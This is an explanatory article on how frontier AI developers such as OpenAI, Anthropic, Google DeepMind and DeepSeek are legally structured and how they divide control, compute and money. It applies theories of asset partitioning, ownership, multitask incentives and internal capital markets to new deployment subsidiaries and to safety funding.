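# The corporate structure of frontier AI labs: separate companies, subsidiaries and the division of resources

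## How the companies behind frontier AI are put together

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of a company, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Each is part of a group of legal entities. A foundation or a trust may appoint the directors, an operating company employs the researchers, and other companies in the group may belong partly to outsiders. This structure determines who can dismiss a chief executive, who bears a loss and whose debts appear in whose accounts. It also gives outsiders some evidence of how a developer divides its money, staff and chips among research, products and safety.

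Developers do not always draw company boundaries where an outsider would expect them. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026), published on 4 May, announced a new firm that would deploy Claude inside mid-sized businesses. A week later OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which places engineers with customers to build systems on OpenAI's models. But OpenAI kept robotics and consumer devices inside the company, although they look much further from a language-model business than installation work does. It considered separating them but shelved the plan, according to City AM's *OpenAI listing plans hit as Altman scraps robotics spin-off idea*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Understanding these choices requires some terms from company law and accounting.

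### Kinds of entity

A parent is a company that controls another company, called its subsidiary. OpenAI is the parent of the Deployment Company, which it controls and majority-owns alongside nineteen partners that are investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators. A parent must report all of a subsidiary's revenue, costs and debt as its own, even if outsiders own a large part of it. This is called consolidation. City AM reports that OpenAI wanted its robotics and device units to raise outside money without worsening its own reported finances, but dropped the plan when it appeared that it would probably have to consolidate them anyway.

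In a joint venture, two or more independent owners found and fund a company together. Anthropic founded its services firm this way with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. A joint venture is also a subsidiary if one of its founders controls it. OpenAI stated that it controls its deployment company. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the ownership split, so it is unclear from the announcement whether Anthropic has to consolidate the new firm in its accounts.

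A spin-off is a unit that becomes its own company, whether or not the parent keeps a stake. Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs, was spun off from DeepMind in 2021, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset*. A departure is when staff leave to start their own company, even if their old employer helps. In August 2026, Jeff Dean and three other senior Google engineers left to found a research company called Discovery Loop. Google became a founding investor and agreed to supply computing capacity, according to Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake-up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026). Anthropic also began as a departure, when a group of researchers left OpenAI and founded it in 2021.

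A special-purpose vehicle is a company set up to own one asset and carry the debt raised against it. If a developer needs a data centre but does not want to borrow the money itself, a vehicle can own the building, take out the loan and collect rent from the developer. The lenders then rely first on the building and the rent for repayment. A holding company owns other companies and leaves most of the operating work to them. Alphabet (2026) describes itself as "a collection of companies, the largest of which is Google".

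Foundations and trusts can hold power over a lab without being ordinary investors. A foundation is a nonprofit with no shareholders, such as the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI's business. In a trust, trustees hold property or powers for a stated purpose. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its board.

The businesses under both bodies are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. This duty doesn't determine who chooses the directors, and a PBC can select them in the same way as any other company.

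Economic ownership is a claim on a company's profits and value, while control is the power to choose its directors and make its main decisions. An ordinary share carries some of each, but several AI developers have separated the two. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) put its holding at roughly 27 percent. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent, yet it alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group.

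The split between ownership and voting power is sharper at Anthropic, where Amazon and the founders have economic stakes of similar size but very different voting power. Amazon owns close to 11 percent of the company in non-voting stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). The seven founders together own about 10 percent, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The Founder LLC, a company the founders set up, also holds a single special share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, that share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits.

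### The main developers in November 2026

In late November 2026 the main developers stood as follows.

| Developer | Legal form | Who controls it | Separate entities and stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC, unlisted, under a nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the whole board | OpenAI Deployment Company (subsidiary) |
| Anthropic | PBC, on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most directors; founders have 50.1% of general votes | Founder LLC; services firm with Blackstone and others |
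| Google DeepMind | Unit of Google, which belongs to the listed holding company Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about 53% of Alphabet's votes | Isomorphic Labs; Alphabet's stake of nearly 10% in Anthropic |
| Meta | Division of the listed company Meta Platforms | Mark Zuckerberg, with over half the votes on under 15% of the shares | Models come from inside the company |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses share the group |
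| Microsoft AI | Division of the listed company Microsoft | No single controlling shareholder | Microsoft's stake in OpenAI Group, about 27% in October 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Private company in Hangzhou, China | Liang Wenfeng, its founder, with 67.4% | Partnership for outside investors; ties to the hedge fund High-Flyer |

Founders hold decisive votes at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and DeepSeek, and at Anthropic they share power with the trust. The exceptions are OpenAI, which is under a nonprofit, and Microsoft, whose shares are widely held. The legal arrangements for founder control differ considerably. Alphabet has three classes of stock, but only Class A and Class B shares can vote at its annual meeting, and each Class B share carries ten votes, according to its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report, contrasts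 SpaceX, where the stock-market listing concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic, where a majority of seven people must agree on how to vote the special share.

OpenAI's ownership percentages are a year old. It has since sought more capital, reportedly at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new investment, and issuing new shares reduces every existing holder's percentage. Because votes are separate from ownership, the Foundation keeps its right to appoint the board even if its stake shrinks.

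Liang is DeepSeek's controlling owner, although people often call High-Flyer its parent. His stake was 67.4 percent, down from 81.65 percent in June, according to registry filings reported in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Liang co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models, and started DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the fund's AI research unit. The fund's profits paid for the launch, according to BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, and DeepSeek later used Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster built from Nvidia chips that High-Flyer had bought before American export controls took effect in 2022.

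Liang kept control of DeepSeek when it first raised outside money in 2026. The round brought in more than $7.4 billion, including about $3 billion of his own. Most outside backers invested through a limited partnership that he manages instead of buying DeepSeek shares directly, and they agreed not to sell for five years, according to *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. The partnership resembles a special-purpose vehicle whose asset is a block of shares.

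The arrangement could affect what DeepSeek works on. Some investors have pressed the company to find more ways to charge users, while Liang has promised to keep pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human thinking in all areas. Investors without votes can argue for products, but they cannot replace him if he prefers research.

### Who owns the company and who gets the chips

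A company can change its legal structure (who owns it and who votes in it) without changing its internal organisation (who reports to whom and which teams get which resources), and vice versa.

Google reorganised DeepMind in August 2026. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the new leadership to Google DeepMind's staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind and run it since, became its chair and gave up daily management. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Google also moved several non-technical groups from DeepMind into its corporate departments. One of them, a team of about 90 people working on AI responsibility, went to the global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbyists, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind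 overhaul* (2026). Some employees worried that the team would lose independence. Google could make all these changes by management decision, without creating a company or changing shareholders' voting rights.

Formal reporting lines do not show everyone's influence either. Sergey Brin has no executive title at Google, but he has steered technical staff and resources towards Gemini and towards AI systems that improve their own code, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google's Sergey Brin Has Reportedly Urged AI Talent To Go All In*, which retells a Reuters investigation. Brin is also a director of Alphabet, and he and Page together hold most of its votes. Those votes help explain his influence on researchers, but shareholdings alone would not show how he uses it.

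Legally separate companies can also work closely together day to day. Anthropic's engineers work alongside those of its new services firm. OpenAI described its Deployment Company as both a standalone business unit and an extension of OpenAI, with links to the research and product teams. Discovery Loop is legally independent of Google but relies on it for computing capacity.

Teams compete hardest for that capacity. Compute means the chips, data-centre space and power a developer uses to train and run its models. Much of the same hardware can train a new model, run a researcher's experiment, test a model for dangerous behaviour or answer customers, but an hour of chip time used for one of these is unavailable for the others. Answering customers, which engineers call serving or inference, takes more compute as sales grow. A developer can move staff between projects in days, but adding data-centre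 capacity takes far longer, so in the short run one team can usually get more compute only if another gets less.

According to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 against revenue of $16.3 billion, or about 55 cents per dollar of revenue. A single equipment lease commits it to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expected it to need more.

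When chips are scarce, the way a lab allocates them shows its priorities. Anthropic limits how much its customers can use Claude, and it raised those limits when it announced a deal for more compute from SpaceX, which owns its competitor xAI. Asianet Newsable reported that senior leaders at Google expected the new chain of command to settle friction over the company's scarce in-house AI chips, known as TPUs. American trade restrictions keep DeepSeek from getting many of the best chips, however much it can pay. Safety work uses the same chips as the rest of the lab, so a well-staffed safety team may still get little done if its experiments have to wait behind a training run. Headcount alone is therefore a poor measure of the resources a safety team has.

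### Evidence about structure and priorities

Company announcements are usually the first evidence to appear, and companies write them to persuade customers, investors and their own staff. They are fairly dependable on names, dates and partners, but less so on motives. Hindustan Times noted that Pichai presented the August changes at DeepMind as a natural next step, but it reported the changes alongside a late Gemini model and the loss of two prominent researchers to competitors. A stated motive may be true, and readers can check it against contracts, accounts and later conduct.

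Charters and stock-market filings carry more weight, since false statements in them can have legal consequences. But a charter establishes powers that may go unused for years. The OpenAI Foundation can replace the directors of OpenAI Group at any time, but the provision does not show what would lead it to do so. A prospectus is also a sales document, and Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic's plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Lawyers, by contrast, favor disclosing risks, because a company that lists a risk in advance is harder to sue over it. Anthropic warned investors that its governance could produce decisions against their financial interests, The Straits Times reported. The warning shows that the company foresees a possible conflict, but it is weak evidence of how the directors would resolve one.

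Press reports cover matters that companies do not publish, such as quarrels over chips, but they often rely on unnamed sources with interests of their own. They can also seem better supported than they are when other outlets repeat them. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* carried a Reuters summary of a story by The Information, a technology news site, that Reuters said it could not immediately verify. The Wall Street Journal's own sources confirmed the partnership and the five-year lock-up. The claims that investors in the partnership have no votes and that a Chinese state fund kept its votes by investing directly come from The Information's story and are less certain.

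Financial accounts are harder to slant, but they sort spending into broad categories, and a headline figure can mislead. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and a positive operating cash flow of about $3.93 billion. About $72.4 billion of the net loss was an accounting charge, recorded because notes convertible into Anthropic's shares had become more valuable. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) cited a fourth figure from the prospectus for the same six months, an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion. The $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure is also only a total, and does not show how many of the chips trained new models, served customers or ran safety experiments.

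## What economics and law predict about separating a business

Readers can more easily check a company's stated reason for creating a separate entity if they know what that reason would lead the company to do. For example, a company that wants outside money has to sell the new entity's shares or debt, while one that only wants to limit its losses can keep every share. Economists and legal scholars have studied such choices for decades, mostly in ordinary businesses such as hotels, printers and insurance agencies. Their theories cover creditors, control over assets, employees' incentives and the division of money inside a company.

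### Separating assets from other people's debts

In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) argue that company law gives a business something its owners could not arrange by contract, a pool of assets that belongs to the company and backs its promises. The company's creditors have first claim on this pool, ahead of the shareholders' personal creditors, which the paper calls affirmative asset partitioning. Limited liability, or defensive asset partitioning, protects the shareholders' own property from the company's creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman consider it less important, since owners and lenders could agree on it by contract. But a company can't sign a contract in advance with every stranger its products might injure, so limited liability matters more for accidents than for loans.

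They illustrate the benefits with a company that runs both hotels and oil fields. Whether it keeps them as two divisions or puts each in a subsidiary, the same board controls both businesses and the total assets are the same. But a firm that supplies linen to the hotels knows the hotel trade and little about oil. If the hotels are a separate company, the supplier can ignore the oil business and will probably offer better terms. The same reasoning applies to anyone the company has an outstanding obligation to, including customers with long supply contracts.

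Separation also has drawbacks. Each business goes bankrupt more easily, because oil profits no longer cover hotel losses. The parent may also be tempted to take assets out of a failing subsidiary before its creditors can collect, and the legal rules against this work imperfectly. Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that separation is more likely to be worthwhile when the businesses are very different, and that within a single group it is worthwhile only in particular circumstances, such as project finance, in which a sponsor puts a toll road or a telephone network into its own company and lenders rely on that project's revenue. Data-centre vehicles follow the same pattern.

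The argument is weaker for units that sell the same AI model. A creditor of a company that installs OpenAI's models for customers has to judge whether those models will stay competitive, so making the installer a separate company saves the creditor little effort. The parent may still want protection from the installer's debts and accidents, but it gives up much of that protection if it guarantees the installer's obligations.

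Ricks (2016), in *Organizational Law As Commitment Device*, describes asset partitioning as the dominant view among business-law scholars, although he emphasizes commitment in his title. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire note in *Evolution of Organizations* that even very small businesses now form legal entities, which was not true in earlier times. The existence of a subsidiary is therefore weak evidence of any particular motive, and its contracts and ownership terms are more informative.

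### Control over what a contract leaves out

A wholly owned subsidiary has the same ultimate decision-makers as a division, but selling the unit to someone else changes who decides. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, explain why this matters. No contract can cover every future situation, so they distinguish specific rights, which the contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. In their theory, owning an asset means holding the residual rights over it.

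Their simplest example is a publisher that orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. If the book sells well and the publisher wants a second print run, which the contract doesn't mention, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. The publisher can pay for the extra run, so the books may still be printed, but the printer gets a larger share of the gain because it can refuse.

Both sides act differently beforehand because they expect that bargain. In the first period of Grossman and Hart's model, two managers make investments that are valuable mainly within their relationship and that a contract cannot specify. In the second period, they bargain over how to use the assets and reach an efficient agreement, because by then the situation is clear and bargaining costs nothing. But a manager who expects the other side to take much of the gain invests too little in the first period.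 Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Suppose a drug company could spend $60 million fitting its laboratories to a developer's AI model. The result would be worth $100 million if the developer later adjusts the model in ways nobody could specify at the start. If the two companies split the $100 million equally, the drug company receives $50 million and loses $10 million. So it doesn't invest, although the project would have been worth $40 million more than it cost. If the drug company owned the model, it could make the adjustments itself and keep the full gain. But the developer's engineers would then have less reason to improve the model, because they would have to bargain for their share.

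Earlier economists, including Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson, had explained why dealings between separate companies go wrong. Grossman and Hart objected that a merger does not remove the problem, since an owner who becomes an employee is as self-interested as before. A parent also cannot make a binding promise to intervene in a subsidiary only when intervention helps, because residual rights are the powers a contract does not specify. They found that common ownership works best when one side's investment matters much more than the other's, and separate ownership works best when both matter.

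Grossman and Hart applied the theory to insurance, where either the agent or the insurer may own the list of clients. Agents who owned their lists generated about 65 percent of premiums in property and casualty insurance, but only about 12 percent in life insurance. This fits the theory, because property customers switch insurers more readily and the agent's effort matters more in keeping them. However, Grossman and Hart chose these figures to illustrate their own theory, and they also discuss a competing explanation based on which side advertises.

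For an AI unit, the most important residual rights concern chips and models. A contract can promise a number of chip-hours, but it can't easily specify who should get extra capacity in a shortage or what the next model should do well. A separate company gains independence only if it holds rights over something it needs. If the parent appoints all the company's directors and supplies all its chips, the parent can still overrule it on most decisions.

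### Measured and unmeasured work

Dividing a company can also change what its employees are paid to do. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to spend more time on the tested skills, but may spend less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure. They showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when one task can be measured well. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonuses should be for other tasks that compete for the same attention.

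The same conflict can arise between product work and safety work. Let t1 be an employee's effort on product work, which managers can measure through sales or user numbers. Let t2 be effort on safety work, which is harder to measure because success often means that no accident happened. The employee's disutility from effort is (t1 + t2)²/2, so each additional unit adds disutility equal to the total effort so far. The employee also cares about safety and values each unit of safety work at 0.2, even without being paid for it.

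With no bonus, the employee maximises 0.2t2 − (t1 + t2)²/2. Product work brings no reward, so t1 = 0. The employee does safety work until the disutility of another unit reaches 0.2, which gives t2 = 0.2.

Now the employer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each unit of product work, and the employee maximises 0.5t1 + 0.2t2 − (t1 + t2)²/2. The employee cares about safety as much as before, but each unit of effort brings 0.5 in product work and only 0.2 in safety work, so all of it goes to the product. The employee works until the burden of another unit of effort reaches 0.5, which gives t1 = 0.5 and t2 = 0.

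| Arrangement | Product work | Safety work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One employee, no bonus | 0 | 0.2 |
| One employee, product bonus of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One employee, product bonus of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Two employees with separate jobs, bonus of 0.5 for the product employee only | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Lowering the bonus restores safety work only if the bonus falls below 0.2, and then the employee does no product work. With two employees in separate jobs, the employer gets both kinds of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar conclusion in a more general model. In it, the employer should give the easily measured tasks and stronger incentives to one worker and the other tasks to a second, even if the two workers are identical.

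Employers can also use rules instead of bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that limits on what employees may do are sensible when performance is hard to measure. In an AI lab, such a rule could reserve some chips for safety research or block a model's release until safety tests are complete.

The worked example depends on the assumption that the employee particularly likes safety work, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are willing to do a certain amount of any kind of work. Under their assumption, an employer can pay one person a fixed wage and ask for a mix of tasks, so weak bonuses may be enough without separate teams.

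The example also assumes that an hour spent on one task makes the other task harder by the full amount. If the tasks interfere less, so that the cost is (t1² + t2²)/2 + 0.2t1t2, the same bonus of 0.5 reduces safety work from 0.2 to about 0.10 instead of to zero. If the last term is subtracted instead of added, so that work on one task makes the other easier, the bonus raises safety work from about 0.21 to about 0.31. An engineer who reduces a model's false statements may learn things that help with both tasks. A researcher who tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon probably benefits less in this way. In the model, the employee's own costs determine how a bonus for one task affects effort on the other, even if the company profits from having both kinds of work.

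The example leaves out several things that matter in a lab. A safety researcher with a fixed wage may have no chips for experiments, and a separate team may find a danger but lack the authority to delay a release. Product engineers may pay less attention to safety once it becomes someone else's job. Holmstrom and Milgrom also caution that employers can't always separate tasks, as when a factory worker chooses between speed and quality on the same item. The argument also supports separating jobs, which a lab can do without forming another company.

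However, ownership can support stronger incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare fast-food franchisees with managers of restaurants that the chain owns. The franchisees paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties, while the managers typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. Franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, so they have a reason to protect it while they pursue sales. Shares in a new AI company could work similarly, rewarding staff for both current sales and future value. But shares give staff a financial reason to prevent harm only if it would reduce the company's value. Shares may also give safety researchers a financial interest in product growth, even if they work in a separate team and get no bonus.

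### Choosing between projects

Headquarters decides how much money each part of a company receives. In *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, Stein (1997) argues that this can create value even when the company cannot raise more money. Unlike a bank, headquarters has the right to take funds from one project and give them to another. Stein called this practice winner-picking and wrote that "headquarters' job is to pick winners and losers in this competition" (quoted in Brusco and Panunzi, 2005).

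Suppose one project turns each dollar into $1.50 and another turns it into $1.10. If each project belongs to a separate company with $50 million to invest, the two companies end up with a total of $130 million. A single headquarters that controlled both projects could put all $100 million into the better one and end up with $150 million. The advantage disappears if outside investors can move the money equally well, or if headquarters picks the wrong project. Stein found that internal allocation may sometimes work better when headquarters oversees a small and focused set of projects.

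Gertner, Scharfstein and Stein argue that an owner who funds a project monitors it more closely than a bank that lends to it, and can more easily find another use for its assets if it fails. But managers have less incentive to be entrepreneurial when the owner can take over what they have built.

Stein's later paper with David Scharfstein, *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, models why headquarters might choose badly. In the model, division managers can spend time improving their chances of getting another job instead of doing useful work. Managers of weak divisions have less to lose from this, because their productive work is worth less. The chief executive then has to offer them something to stay. Outside investors would prefer a cash payment, but the chief executive personally loses less by giving the division a larger investment budget. As a result, strong divisions subsidise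 weak ones. The problem is worst when the divisions differ greatly in strength and the chief executive has weak financial incentives.

In an AI lab, extra compute could serve the same purpose as an extra budget. A chief executive might give more compute to a researcher's doubtful project to keep the researcher from accepting an outside offer.

Scharfstein and Stein cite studies in which diversified companies had lower stock-market values than comparable groups of specialised ones. They also note that acquirers in the 1980s broke up diversified companies because they expected the parts to run better alone. Some researchers dispute the evidence on value. Even if it is correct, it does not prove that separation improves a business, since companies may diversify because their original business is already struggling. Brusco and Panunzi reported wide agreement that diversified companies had lower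 values, but much less agreement about why. The evidence on internal funding is still mixed, according to *Capturing Value From Investment Opportunities Under Product-Market Competition* (2025).

A spin-off also doesn't imply that a unit was weak. *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets* (Dai, Giroud and colleagues, 2020) shows in a model that a company may spin off a productive division to increase its available cash. An AI developer with large chip bills could spin off a promising unit for the same reason.

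Winner-picking can put safety research at a disadvantage because it usually has no revenue of its own. If headquarters ranks projects by expected sales, safety comes near the bottom. A chief executive who values safety more can fund it generously, but the next one can reverse that decision. A separate safety organisation with its own money and a binding claim on chips would be better protected, although it could lose access to the developer's unreleased models.

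### The case for keeping one company

Most of a frontier lab's businesses depend on the same models, unlike those of a company that owns hotels and oil fields. The lab can train a model once and use it in a chatbot, a coding tool and a service for large companies. If one of those businesses becomes a separate company, it needs a licence to the model that covers the price, access to later versions and the ownership of any improvements. The two companies must also decide who can use customer data and who pays if an update breaks a product. In Grossman and Hart's terms, each question the contract leaves open gives one side a chance to hold up the other.

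The units also share chips, which a single management can move between uses as needs change. Separate companies would have to negotiate each transfer, and the company that owns the chips could demand a high price in a shortage. Gertner and colleagues attribute the ability to redeploy assets to internal finance, and that ability is most useful here. A lab with a few closely related projects also resembles the focused company in which Stein expects headquarters to allocate money well.

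Grossman and Hart assume that an owner can audit a separate company as thoroughly as a subsidiary if the contract allows it, so a need to share information doesn't justify common ownership by itself. A unit's staff may also invest more in their work if headquarters can't take the results. The case for one company is strongest when units use the same models and need the same chips at short notice, and it weakens when a unit has its own laboratories, customers and regulators.

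### Losses and control in the accounts

Separation can change a parent's reported results even if the business stays the same. Suppose a parent earns an operating profit of $2 billion from its own business, and a unit loses $1 billion. If the parent owns 70 percent of the unit and controls it, it must consolidate the whole loss, so its reported operating profit is $1 billion. The parent then adds back $0.3 billion, the outside owners' 30 percent share of the loss, to calculate the profit that belongs to its own shareholders.

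If the parent owns 30 percent and has influence but not control, its operating profit stays at $2 billion. Its $0.3 billion share of the loss usually appears as a single line below operating profit. The comparison of the two cases below leaves out tax and interest.

| Billions of dollars | 70% stake with control | 30% stake without control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent's own operating profit | 2.0 | 2.0 |
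| Unit's loss included in operating profit | −1.0 | 0 |
| Reported operating profit | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Outsiders' share of the loss, added back | +0.3 | 0 |
| Parent's share of the loss, as one line | 0 | −0.3 |
| Profit for the parent's shareholders | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last row differs because the parent owns a different percentage of the unit in each case. If it owned 70 percent without control, its operating profit would be $2 billion and its share of the loss would be $0.7 billion, leaving the same $1.3 billion as in the first case. Losing control therefore raises the parent's operating profit and removes the unit's revenue and debt from its consolidated figures, but does not by itself reduce the loss its shareholders bear.

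A parent that sells most of the votes in a subsidiary may still have to consolidate it. American accounting rules have a separate test for variable interest entities. These include companies whose owners have put in too little money to finance the business without further support, and companies whose owners lack the votes to direct the main activities. A lender, guarantor or supplier may have more power over such a company, and more at risk in it, than the shareholders do. A company must consolidate a variable interest entity if it directs the activities that most affect the entity's results and could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits from the entity.

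For example, an AI developer might hold 30 percent of the votes in a thinly funded robotics company, with outsiders holding the rest. If the developer has a contractual right to decide what the company makes, supplies its AI model and guarantees its loans, it may still have to consolidate the company. The company's $1 billion loss would then reduce the developer's operating profit again. To keep the loss out, the developer would have to give up real power over the company or financial exposure to it, which may defeat the commercial purpose of the arrangement.

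### Motives and the marks they leave

Each motive for separating a business would lead to somewhat different terms. These terms often appear in share registers, charters, contracts or accounts, and some would be evidence against a company's stated motive.

| Motive | Mark it would leave | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside capital | Investors put new money into the unit in return for its own shares or debt | The parent supplies nearly all the money |
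| Limits on liability | The unit holds the risky assets and contracts, with enough money to meet normal claims and no parent guarantee | The parent guarantees the unit's obligations |
| Staff equity | Employees receive shares or options in the unit and have a way to sell them | Staff receive only the parent's shares |
| Focus | The unit has its own chief executive, budget and reserved chips | The parent still sets its priorities and can take its chips |
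| Losses kept off the parent's accounts | The parent gives up enough control and exposure to avoid consolidation | The parent goes ahead although it has to consolidate the unit |
| Protection of a mission | Directors or trustees have powers that investors cannot easily remove | The owner can change the purpose or replace the directors at will |
| Neutrality towards customers or partners | The unit can work with the parent's competitors, use their models and withhold customer data from the parent | The unit must favour the parent's models |
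| Tax and regulation | The location, legal form or timing follows a specific rule or licence | The company uses the same structure where the rule doesn't apply |

An outside investor's stake could indicate a need for money, a wish to avoid consolidation or an alliance with a useful partner. A company that only needs money can sell a minority stake and keep control, but one that wants the losses off its accounts has to give up control, even if it has plenty of cash. OpenAI's reported decision to shelve its robotics and devices plan once consolidation looked likely fits a wish to avoid consolidation better than a need for money.

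The benefits of focus and staff equity are harder to attribute to legal separation, because a company can give a division its own managers, budget and bonuses without making it a separate entity. A mission written into a wholly owned subsidiary's charter has little protection if the parent can rewrite the charter or replace the board. Protecting it requires terms that limit the parent's power or give someone else the right to enforce the mission against the parent.

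## Stated reasons for new deployment and drug-discovery companies

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each set up a company whose engineers install AI models for business customers. Alphabet created Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn DeepMind's research on proteins into medicines. All three companies depend on work done at a frontier lab, but their founders divided control, costs and staff differently. Readers can check the founders' stated reasons against those terms.

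### The OpenAI Deployment Company

Many businesses pay for access to an AI model but struggle to build it into their daily work. One remedy is to send forward deployed engineers, who work inside the customer's organisation and build systems for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook* reports that the data-analytics company Palantir developed this method from the mid-2000s because its platform was nearly unusable without heavy customisation.

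OpenAI launched the Deployment Company on 11 May 2026 to do this work with its own models. The private equity firm TPG leads the nineteen partners, which include the Spanish bank BBVA and the consultancies McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company. The company started with more than $4 billion to expand and buy other firms. At the launch, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. In July, the Deployment Company agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. That purchase would raise the number of engineers to several hundred, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*. The companies didn't disclose the price.

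OpenAI said it made the company a standalone unit so that it could develop "the operating model, pace, and customer focus this work requires". It also said the company would remain an extension of OpenAI, so that its engineers could design systems around abilities OpenAI expected future models to have. These aims are in some tension, because a standalone unit can set its own pace but still needs OpenAI to share its plans if it is to build for unreleased models.

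According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Launches $4 Billion Enterprise AI Deployment Venture* (2026), investors valued the company at $10 billion before their investment. At that price, $4 billion of ordinary shares would have given them about 29 percent of the company. OpenAI reportedly contributed $500 million, with an option to add $1 billion, and controls the company through shares with extra votes.

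Tech Times also reported that OpenAI's partners have a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5 percent a year for five years, and that their profits are capped. If the return compounds, $4 billion would grow to about $9 billion. An investor in a young company normally has neither a guarantee nor a cap, so these terms look more like a loan than a purchase of shares. Tech Times gave no source for the guarantee, though it cited Axios for the valuation and The Next Web for OpenAI's contribution. If OpenAI backs the guarantee, it bears much of the risk that its partners appear to have taken on, but if only the Deployment Company does, the guarantee is worth no more than that company's assets.

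At the end of July the Deployment Company was still choosing its first customers and planned to give priority to businesses with long-standing ties to OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by 赵 in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*. OpenAI was also lending the company some of its in-house deployment team. Arnaud Fournier, the company's chief technology officer, had led more than a hundred engineers doing deployment work inside OpenAI.

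The same report describes an OpenAI engineer's work at BBVA, where staff had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk. The engineer gave them a new design in which some AI agents check the output of others, and accuracy rose from under 60 percent to 80 percent. The figures come from BBVA, which is not a neutral source because it is an investor in the Deployment Company. The case also shows that OpenAI could do this kind of work with an ordinary internal team.

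### Anthropic's services firm

Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says the services firm is intended for community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems because they lack the staff to build and run advanced AI systems. For example, engineers might work with the doctors and IT staff of a group of medical practices to build tools for documentation, medical coding and insurance approvals.

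Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said that demand for Claude was growing faster than any single delivery method could meet, and that the new firm would add engineers and investors' capital. A joint press release from Anthropic (2026) and its partners called the firm a standalone entity, with Anthropic's engineers embedded in its team. They would work closely with Anthropic's researchers because Claude can change monthly or even weekly, and customers' systems have to keep up.

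On 21 May the firm also acquired its core team by buying Fractional AI, a San Francisco company that builds AI systems for businesses, SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026) reported. Fractional had been an OpenAI partner for eleven months, until the acquisition, according to MarketScale. On 15 July the firm took the name Ode with Anthropic, or Ode for short. Fractional's co-founders, Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, became Ode's chief executive and chief technology officer, Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced. Goldman Sachs was a founding partner in May, but the July announcement lists it only as a member of the wider investor group.

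The best clue to who owns Ode is a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Collaborates With Blackstone, Goldman Sachs, Others*. It said Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman would each invest about $300 million of the $1.5 billion total. If ownership is proportional to investment, each has about 20 percent. But Anthropic might have received extra shares for its technology, or the partners might have divided the votes differently from the shares.

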